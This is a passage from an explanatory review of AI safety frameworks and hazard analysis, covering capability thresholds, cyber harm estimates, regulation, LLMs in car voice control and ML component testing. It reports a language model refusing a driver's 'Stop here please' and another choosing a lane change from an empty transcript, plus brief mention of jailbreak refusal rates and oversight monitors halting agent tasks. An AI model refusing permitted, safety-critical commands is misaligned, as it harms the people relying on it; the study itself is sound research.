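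Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in California's AI law. To get below that figure, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level with public access. Refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks would not be enough on its own, although the tests behind that percentage use deliberately difficult prompts and OpenAI has other safeguards.

The threshold they propose is simpler than this calculation. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all with a fixed amount of computation. To keep one lucky run from triggering this requirement, the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate must also be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is always above zero after a single success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from about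 0.25% to 44.5%, so one lucky run can still trigger the requirement.

A larger problem is that the threshold does not follow from the harm estimate. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly all of it from phishing and other simple crimes. That is about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark, so a threshold based on expected harm would have to be much lower. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, and justify it by the change from models that never completed the attack to models that sometimes do.

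The dollar figures are also very uncertain, as they explain. The $500 billion figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They assumed the effects of the different release conditions without citing a source. A second way of estimating the success rate gives 8.4% instead of 60%. They leave out any benefit from defenders using AI, and they compare a yearly total with a legal limit that applies to a single incident. Their firmest conclusion is that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, since even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. The estimate for vetted users could easily change.

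They propose no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no rates to measure. No existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold is based on the speed of progress rather than expected harm. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as an earlier trend over at least three months. On an index that combines many tests, Mythos Preview scored 161, and a model that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, which is below the threshold.

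Anterola and colleagues chose the factor of five because it matches OpenAI's threshold. Five times the trend for three months also produces as much extra progress as twice the trend for a year, which is how they interpret Anthropic's threshold. But a company that sustained 2.7 times the trend for a year would make more extra progress than either, without ever crossing the shared threshold. A second limit on total progress over a year would cover this case.

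### Capability, risk and the choice of baseline

The main criticism of capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. In the table of release conditions, the model's capability is the same in every row, but the estimated harm varies by a factor of more than 10,000.

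Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to added harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

A threshold can also be too vague to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, read literally, described help that "many models already" give. It argued that this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and did not treat its new model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can set aside its wording when a model appears to meet it.

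Another dispute concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. Its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported.

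Comparing a new model with those already available makes some sense, because holding it back prevents little harm if criminals can already use an equally capable one. But a baseline that moves with the market can hide a large increase in harm. Suppose each new model makes attacks 10% more harmful than the best model already available. Every developer can describe its contribution as small, yet after ten releases the harm is 2.6 times as high. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that companies could weaken their standards together if each measures its risk against its competitors. A fixed baseline, such as 2021, would make the total increase visible.

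### How much risk companies say they accept

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

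OpenAI's framework includes numbers in its definition of severe harm, but only for how bad the harm would be. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a probability that would count as sufficient. A carmaker with a budget of harm has to state both severity and probability, so outsiders can check the evidence against the limit.

The scores cover only the companies' written frameworks, not their practices, and several frameworks have changed since. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they scored against.

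Developers reply that methods from older industries do not transfer easily. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as something to work towards. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Developers also argue that one company's caution achieves little if others do not follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry.

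The first reply is a good reason for not stating a precise probability of catastrophe, but a weaker excuse for vague commitments, since a company can say exactly what it will do at a threshold without knowing that probability. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion, so much of the improvement does not depend on new science.

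### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is much higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

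California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law does not penalise a company for missing an industry-wide threshold. This could reward vagueness, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" is harder to fine than one that promises to stop training at a specific test score.

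### When a carmaker installs a general-purpose model

Capability thresholds concern catastrophes, but a model far below all of them can still misunderstand a driver. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli et al., 2026) examines this problem using Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. One model transcribes the driver's speech, and a language model then chooses a command for the car. The researchers gave each of four language models 30 spoken instructions in a test setup.

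The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, and 4.6 seconds at worst. A depot van at 25 mph would travel about 20 metres in 1.8 seconds and more than 50 metres in 4.6 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

Some of the responses were also dangerous. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another run, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription was empty. Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a lane change to the left.

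Thirty instructions are too few to estimate how often such failures would happen on the road, and newer models may respond faster. But the tests show that these failures can happen, which is enough to include them in a hazard analysis.

The carmaker has to deal with them although it did not train the model and usually can't inspect or change it. The study's safety argument suggests roughly this division of work:

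| Task | Model's provider | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | Sets capability thresholds and applies safeguards | Controls access through the car |
| General behaviour, including refusals | Trains and tests the model | Tests it with driving commands and adds instructions |
| Response time | Determines how much computation the model needs | Sets a limit, and chooses a model and hardware that meet it |
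| Safety goals for the vehicle | Supplies information about the model | Derives the goals and shows that the car meets them |

The provider's safeguards can create hazards for the carmaker. A model that refuses suspicious requests is safer as a chatbot, but in a car it could kill someone by refusing to stop. Similarly, when OpenAI's monitoring of Astra detects possible unauthorised behaviour while another company's software is using the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work. A carmaker can't require the provider to remove such safeguards for everyone, so the car has to remain safe when the model's answer is wrong, late or missing.

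Feakins and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of a simple keyword rule, which correctly chose "stop" for the instruction that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused. A carmaker could use the same kind of rule for some commands, such as "stop", so that the car acts on them without waiting for a language model.

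## Whether hazards can be listed completely and rated consistently

Each of the four methods requires people to first list hazardous events, incident types, unsafe control actions or ways to misuse a model. If analysts leave a hazard off the list, no safety goal will cover it, and if they rate a listed hazard too low, its goal will be too weak.

### Complete incidents, incomplete causes

Warg and colleagues claim that their incident types cover all hazards, because every conceivable incident belongs to one of them. They argue that a list of situations cannot be complete in this way, because an automated vehicle can meet a virtually infinite number of them.

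The claim holds for the goals themselves. In the depot, a collision with the technician behind the parked van counts against one of the two limits for pedestrians, even if no analyst ever thought of that situation. But an engineer has to imagine the scenario, and not just know the limit, to see that the aisle must stay closed until both technicians have left. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios and failures, but at the design stage, after they have set the goals. The search for causes is still as open-ended as before.

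An overlooked cause also undermines the evidence that the vehicle meets its goals. Suppose the known causes of faster collisions in the depot add up to 0.15 per million hours, below the limit of 0.2. If an overlooked cause adds another 0.1, the depot exceeds its limit even though the engineers calculated a comfortable margin. Learning this from operating experience would take too long. The engineers would need about 15 million hours without such a collision to support the limit with 95% confidence, which would take the depot's 50 vans 150 years.

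Warg and colleagues concede that incident types are also harder to define when the automated vehicle merely provokes an incident between other road users. A battery fire in a parked van would need its own type. A type called "anything else" would complete any list, but engineers could neither estimate the injuries it would cover nor design against it.

The classification is more useful once vehicles are in service, because the operator can tell from a rise in collisions that something is wrong before anyone understands the cause.

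### How much two teams overlap

Some of the most direct evidence on what analysts miss comes from hospitals, which use failure mode and effects analysis to examine medical procedures. In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust separately analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all failures, the total was 50 ÷ 0.34, or about 147. The teams listed 83 between them, which leaves about 64 that neither found. Some failures are easier to spot than others, which would make the true total higher, but the teams may also have described some of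 the same failures in different words, which would make it lower.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the lists against incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports. The HAZOP guideword "none" might have prompted the teams to consider omitted doses. With only 22 incidents, the true share of foreseen incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%.

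Teams also disagree about how often accidents will happen. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven European teams that analysed the same ammonia store. The teams had the same documents and agreed on common assumptions, but their estimated frequencies for the same accidents differed widely. Teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, while those that used deterministic methods could reach completely different rankings.

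An agreed ranking is enough to decide what to work on first, but a budget of harm requires the frequencies themselves. Stating a margin of error may not help much. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' estimates varied much more widely than the error range each team gave for its own estimate.

### Whether experts agree on a grade

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested agreement on ASILs by asking twelve car-safety practitioners, in three groups of four, to rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they gave participants rules for rating severity and controllability from factors such as speed and distance.

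| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two grades apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups gave the collision the second-highest grade, while the third thought ordinary quality management was enough. With the rules, the groups agreed on a grade only once, and partly by luck, because one group had rated the severity S2 and the others S1, but both ratings led to the same grade. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they thought it would obviously be E4, but for the collision, the groups disagreed more about exposure than about either of the other scales.

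Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since eight of the twelve participants had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. But each round lasted only 25 minutes, and participants had less information than they would on a real project. Some of the rules were also strange. One rated a pod at 11 to 16 km/h as easier to control than a slower one when less than 6 metres and less than a second remained before a collision.

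Khastgir and colleagues add that carmakers prefer lower grades because they cost less to meet. A company that could defend either of two grades therefore has a reason to choose the lower one, so disagreements may not cancel out across the industry.

Published ratings usually don't show this kind of disagreement. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre individually scored 34 possible failures on 10-point scales. For half of the failures, their scores for severity, likelihood or ease of detection varied by more than 5 points. They then met and agreed on one score for each, so the final table doesn't show which scores they had disagreed on.

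Multiplying such ratings is also a problem, because they only put failures in order. Shebl and colleagues point out that scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, probability and detectability give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216, and nothing justifies that difference. The scoring system that Berger describes for STPA also multiplies ratings and has the same weakness.

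Raters can agree much more closely when the questions are specific. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of security threats to a payment system for AI agents, eight people answered 21 detailed questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity from their answers. The calculated severity matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). In another security study, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 safeguards on a four-level scale. They agreed exactly on 60% and were at most one level apart on 96.7%.

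A one-level difference between raters would matter more in a car, where it often changes the ASIL. Security raters can also look up many of their answers in specifications or code, whereas controllability depends on how people will react in traffic. Detailed questions would probably help carmakers too, but Khastgir's results suggest that the rules need careful testing first.

### STPA against older methods

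If different teams find different hazards, a better method might help. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure mode analysis. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft.

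The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it. This supports the claim that STPA widens the search. However, because the study measured success by the number of distinct requirements, it doesn't show that the additional ones would have prevented accidents.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison by Leveson and others, based on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA revealed hazards that the standard aviation process had left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Its supporters say it is strongest in these areas, but Leveson invented the method and would be expected to use it well. Neither comparison had several experienced teams use each method, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from STPA and how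 much from the people using it.

STPA still depends on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues write that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They consider this normal, and argue that the method at least leaves a record of the judgements for others to check. But the record covers only the judgements analysts know they are making. If nobody thinks of the depot's maintenance team, for example, reviewers will have no entry about it to question.

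### Language models as hazard analysts

Engineers can also widen the search by asking a language model. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, gave two groups of four engineers the same emergency braking system to analyse. The group with an AI tool took 20 hours, compared with 100 for the other group, and the researchers report that it found 20% more hazards.

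The time saving is large enough to be interesting, but the gain in hazards found is weak evidence. The two hospital teams, working without AI, each found 33 failures that the other missed, so a 20% difference between two groups could easily come from who was in them. The researchers also scored the AI-assisted group's coverage as 100% without an independent list of all the hazards, so a hazard that both groups missed would not have lowered the score.

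*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with 3,000 hazard assessments from real car projects. All of them concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The situations vary in speed, weather, type of road and who is nearby. Certified safety engineers wrote the original assessments. Two more engineers then reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

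That is far better agreement than in Khastgir's workshop, but the tasks were different. The reviewers had trained on the same definitions and difficult examples, and they checked existing ratings instead of assigning their own. The 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings, so it doesn't show how often two engineers would independently choose the same ASIL.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They used two prompts with each model, one asking for a direct answer and the other for written reasoning first, which gives 18 combinations of model and prompt. Both prompts included three solved examples before each case.

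The main measure for ratings was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a grade is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's answers with that grade that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that grade that the model rates correctly. A perfect score is 1.

The researchers also wrote a few fixed rules for comparison, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

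| Rating | Best model | Fixed rules | Combinations the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score, 0.261. The cases have only four grades, from QM to ASIL C, so choosing among them at random would score up to about 0.25. GPT-5.5 looks better on plain accuracy, with 41.5% of its grades correct.

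Writing out the reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A to C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for ASIL C alone it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Accuracy can hide this problem because QM is so common in the data that a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often. The highest accuracy, 53.3%, came from a Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning.

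When they answered directly, all nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk. But they were poor at describing the hazardous event. The best score for tracing how the malfunction leads to harm was 0.2 (1.8 on the original scale of 1 to 5). They often left out details such as a slope or the distance to the next car. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores correlated well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

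Wu and colleagues conclude that current models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than risk assessment. The low scores for hazardous events weaken the case for using models even for exploration and documentation. The test also started from a known malfunction, so it couldn't show whether a model would find a hazard that the engineers had missed.

The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the Claude models, which may do considerably better. Wu and colleagues also give no score for human engineers who rate the cases without seeing the original answers. If such engineers disagree as much as Khastgir's did, even an excellent model could not score close to 1.

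Engineers can also use a model only to suggest things for them to check. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, asked GPT-5.5 which conditions might cause a car to miss pedestrians, then reviewed and shortened the list. Of 200 test images chosen by these conditions, 98.5% exposed relevant failures, compared with 34.0% of random images. However, a failure counted only if the image showed one of the chosen conditions, and 366 of the 1,000 available images did. The rate for random images could therefore reach only about 37% on average, even if the detector failed on every relevant image.

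### How one rating changes the work

A case from the SAFARI benchmark shows how a single rating can change the ASIL. A car slowing down at 40 km/h towards an urban intersection produces unwanted drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers and the model agreed on severity S3 and exposure E4 but disagreed on controllability. The engineers chose C1, which gives ASIL B, and the model chose C3, which gives ASIL D.

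The car would cover 33 metres in 3 seconds. A driver who reacts within a second and brakes hard could stop in about 20 metres, if the brakes can overcome the drive force, so the engineers' rating is reasonable. The same rating would be much harder to defend for a driverless van, where only the person crossing could react.

ASIL D calls for more testing than ASIL B. Khastgir and colleagues list five kinds of software test from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. For ASIL B, the standard highly recommends two of them, which check the software's requirements and interfaces. For ASIL D, it highly recommends all five, including tests that deliberately introduce faults. A carmaker that followed the model would spend more than necessary if the engineers were right. If they were wrong, a carmaker that followed them would test too little.

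In principle, an experiment could decide between controllability ratings. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer than 90%. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compared the judgements of 15 experts with those of 49 non-experts in seven simulated driving scenarios. If 49 drivers all avoided a collision, that would rule out C3 with 95% confidence, but showing that a situation is C1 would take about 300 drivers.

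### Tracing incidents back to the analysis

Agreement between two teams doesn't show that their analyses are right, because both can overlook the same hazard. A better test is to take hazards first discovered in service and look for them in the original analysis, as Shebl and colleagues did with the antibiotics. For each hazard, an investigator would record whether the analysts had missed it, rated it too low, or rated it correctly but chosen a safeguard that failed. Better brainstorming might help with missed hazards but not with failed safeguards.

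Incidents in service come disproportionately from hazards that the analysts missed, because a hazard that analysts find and engineers remove never causes an incident. Shebl's study avoided this bias because the incidents had happened before the teams did their analysis. For a new vehicle, investigators would also have to count the hazards that the design had removed.

To compare methods, several experienced teams could analyse the same vehicle before its release, some with STPA and others with HAZOP or failure mode analysis. A few years later, investigators could check which lists had included the hazards that turned up. They could test language models the same way, as long as the models' training data ended before those hazards became public.

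The new UN rules require manufacturers to update their hazard lists, but an updated list is no use for this test if the manufacturer has overwritten the original. Approval authorities could easily solve this by keeping a dated copy of the first analysis, including the ratings the team disagreed on.

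## Turning a safety goal into requirements on a learned component

Once a team has agreed on a safety goal, it has to decide which parts of the system must meet it. One goal from the depot's budget limits van collisions with people at 10 km/h or more to 0.2 per million hours. The engineers can require the trained detector to find nearly everyone and then test whether it does. Or they can assume it will sometimes fail badly and add simpler parts that keep the van safe when it does.

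A strict requirement on the detector can take decades to verify. Simpler parts are easier to check, but they may stop the vans more often and can miss some of the detector's failures.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes how to set requirements for the learned component. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change afterwards. It starts from the system's safety requirements and acceptable risk, so the team must already have done its hazard analysis.

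Engineers first work out how the component could contribute to each hazard, then give it a requirement that doesn't mention machine learning. In one example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detection component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The requirement can be less demanding if a conventional part or a person provides a backup. If the backup is a person, the engineers have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

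The next step is to translate this into measurable requirements. A detector typically draws a box around each person in an image, so one requirement might be that no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Hawkins and colleagues call for both performance and robustness requirements in every case. Performance requirements set numerical targets, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels or identifying whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements state the variations over which the model must keep performing, such as changes in lighting or in a person's pose. A robustness requirement on pose would cover the depot's crouching worker.

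The engineers then derive requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Checking the data against a requirement for balance would have exposed this before training.

Finally, the team checks that the requirements still capture the intent of the safety goal. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a component that meets them and see whether the whole system stays safe. If the simulated van still hits people, the requirements are wrong, even if the real detector meets them.

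This check is important because much can go wrong in the translation. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they can specify, which is especially wide when a model takes over judgements that a person used to make. Their own example illustrates the problem because it does not connect an accuracy of 0.93 to a number of injuries. If all the errors were missed people, a detector could meet that figure while missing several people in every hundred.

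### What the car industry's guidance adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the car industry's guidance on AI. Like AMLAS, it leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle's engineers and begins with the requirements they pass down. Clause 9 of the final draft covers how to refine these requirements for supervised learning. Engineers define more precisely the range of inputs the model must handle (the input space), limit how often it may produce outputs that aren't good enough for safe use (output insufficiencies), and choose metrics, measurements and thresholds.

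Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to trace each requirement on the model back to the safety of the vehicle, but gives no specific method for doing so. Werling and colleagues make a similar complaint about ISO 21448, noting that its guidance assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component, which is the hardest part of the work.

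Nolte and colleagues also argue that engineers blame AI for difficulties that come from the open world. The designers of a detector made entirely of hand-written rules would also need to define the conditions in the depot carefully, and they would fail to foresee some of them. Trained models add difficulties of their own. For example, their workings are opaque, and a slight change in input can change their output a lot. Replacing the model with conventional software would therefore remove only some of the problems.

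### A detection requirement for the depot

Invented figures can illustrate the missing calculation for the depot. Suppose the engineers reserve half the limit on faster collisions, 0.1 per million hours, for people the building's sensors miss. The other half covers everything else, such as failed brakes and wrong predictions of where someone will walk. A fast van comes across a person in its path once every 10 hours. If the sensors miss that person, one encounter in ten ends in a faster collision. In the other nine, the person steps aside or the van's own emergency braking slows it enough.

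The highest acceptable probability of a miss is then 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 100,000 encounters.

The engineers also have to define what counts as a miss. At 25 mph, a van covers 11 metres per second. If it starts braking half a second after detection and slows at 4 m/s², it needs about 21 metres to stop. Detection at 15 metres is too late, so the engineers could require detection at 25 metres to leave a margin. No detector can meet this requirement for a worker who steps out from between two parked vans 5 metres ahead. That hazard needs a different measure, such as a lower speed wherever parked vans could hide someone.

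Following the topics in clause 9, the engineers would next define the input space. It would include people who are standing, crouching, carrying parcels or wearing winter clothes, in every kind of light, on wet floors and in the steam of the washing station. They could then set a limit for each way in which the output might fall short:

| Output insufficiency | Metric | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person too late or not at all | Encounters without a detection by 25 metres | 1 in 100,000 |
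| They place the person in the wrong position | Distance from the true position | 0.5 metres |
| They detect a person who isn't there | False stops | 1 per 100 van-hours |

The last limit keeps the system usable. Without it, a detector that reports people everywhere would meet the first limit, but the vans would never move.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Most areas of the depot floor are empty most of the time. If one camera image in a hundred contains a person, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate.

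Counting only images that contain people helps, but the requirement has to count encounters instead of images, because two detectors with the same average per image can differ greatly in risk. Suppose two detectors each find the person in 99% of images that contain one. The first misses single images at random. Each miss lasts about a tenth of a second, because the central computer updates its picture ten times a second, and a fast van moves about a metre in that time. The second finds 99 of every 100 workers in every image they appear in, but never finds the hundredth, who is crouching. Its miss rate per encounter is 1 in 100, a thousand times the depot's limit.

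Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. Hawkins and colleagues compare misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph with misreading it as 70 mph. Each counts as one error, but the second is much more dangerous. They warn that relying too heavily on any single measure can produce a system that meets its acceptance criteria and still behaves in ways nobody intended.

An average also depends on how often each condition appears in the test. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore weights its results by an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. It combines this with evidence on how the model handles small changes to each input, and estimates the probability that the model misclassifies a random input in service. This estimate is much closer to what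 a budget of harm requires, but because it is an average, it can be low even when the risk is high in one place, such as the washing station.

Engineers can't test every combination of conditions, and changing one condition at a time can mislead them. Werling and colleagues show this with simulated tests of how far away a sensor detects a car that is partly blocking the lane. In the first 100 tests, they changed one of four factors at a time and concluded that the other car's angle probably didn't matter. In a second set of 96 tests, they used all 16 combinations of the four factors and found that the angle did matter. In the equation that generated the data, the angle has no effect at low speed but a large one at high speed, and they hadn't varied the angle at high speed in the first set.

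Test results also depend on how the data are labelled. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled medical images. The same model's error rate was 30% lower when the specialists settled disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. In the depot, if the people labelling the test data overlook one worker in 10,000, the test cannot verify a limit of one in 100,000.

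### How a fault tree divides the failure probability

Engineers can use a fault tree to divide a limit among a system's parts. They add the rates of alternative causes, as in the depot's split between missed detections and everything else, and multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together. To apply this to learned components, Dong and colleagues find the hazards with an extended form of HAZOP, then derive each component's limit with a quantitative fault tree. They consider this the most practical solution for now because they don't think there is a definitive one yet.

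Multiplication is what makes redundancy so attractive. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimate for each sensor is

(misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The added numbers prevent a sensor with no misses from counting as perfect after only 1,000 encounters.

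The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian. If the failures are independent, the probability is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1.1 in 100,000. This is only just above the depot's limit. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the design cuts the amount of testing by a factor of 100.

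The voting rule is a compromise between misses and false alarms. If any one sensor could trigger the brakes, the calculated probability of a miss would fall to about 6 in a billion, but a false alarm from any sensor would stop the vehicle. An unnecessary emergency stop is dangerous on a motorway but mostly a nuisance in a depot, where the operator might reasonably prefer to let any one sensor trigger the brakes.

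All these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 encounters, something makes at least two of them miss the same person. The probability of not braking is then about 1 in 10,000 plus 1.1 in 100,000, or 1.1 in 10,000, which is ten times higher than with independent failures alone. Reducing the chance failures of individual sensors would barely change this result.

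The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this problem, because a shared failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of not appearing in them. The team could have good data for each sensor and a correct formula, and still underestimate the risk tenfold.

Shared causes are common in perception. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar algorithms can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. In the depot, steam could affect the cameras and the lidar at the same time.

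BMW's team reduced the overlap by using sensors with different physical principles and training their models on separate data sets. It also moved from fault trees to Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other. In a fault tree, each event either happens or doesn't, so a person detected slightly late counts as missed. With a Bayesian network, the team can use the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle and simulate the car's speed at impact.

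ISO 26262 lets a team lower the ASIL of redundant parts only if each part could meet the original requirement by itself. None of the three BMW sensor channels can do so, because each one sometimes misses an object. All three therefore keep the original ASIL, even though an error in any one of them is unlikely to affect the car.

### How much testing a low rate needs

A team that does not want to assume independence can test the complete detection system and count its misses. If the probability of a miss is p, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, so the team needs about 3/p encounters without a miss to support a limit of p with 95% confidence.

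| Limit on missed detections | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the depot) | 300,000 |
| 1 in 2 million (BMW's partly blocked lane) | 6 million |

Werling and colleagues put the last figure at about 2 million, because their formula estimates an average instead of an upper limit. This is less strict, since a system that fails on average once in 2 million encounters has a 37% chance of getting through 2 million tests without a failure. BMW can't run either number of tests, because the situation is rare on the road and staging it 2 million times on a test track would take far too long.

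The depot's 50 vans run 100,000 hours a year, so they would have about 10,000 relevant encounters in that time. Collecting 300,000 would take 30 years, and a single miss would raise the number needed to about 474,000. Strictly speaking, the count would also start again whenever the developer retrained the model.

Using three sensors that vote reduces the testing only to the extent that engineers have other reasons to believe the sensors fail separately. If the sensors are independent and equally good, each needs a miss rate of about 1 in 550 for the vote to reach 1 in 100,000. About 1,600 encounters without a miss, or about two months of operation, would support that rate. But the team would also have to show that shared failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, and testing this directly takes the same 300,000 encounters as before.

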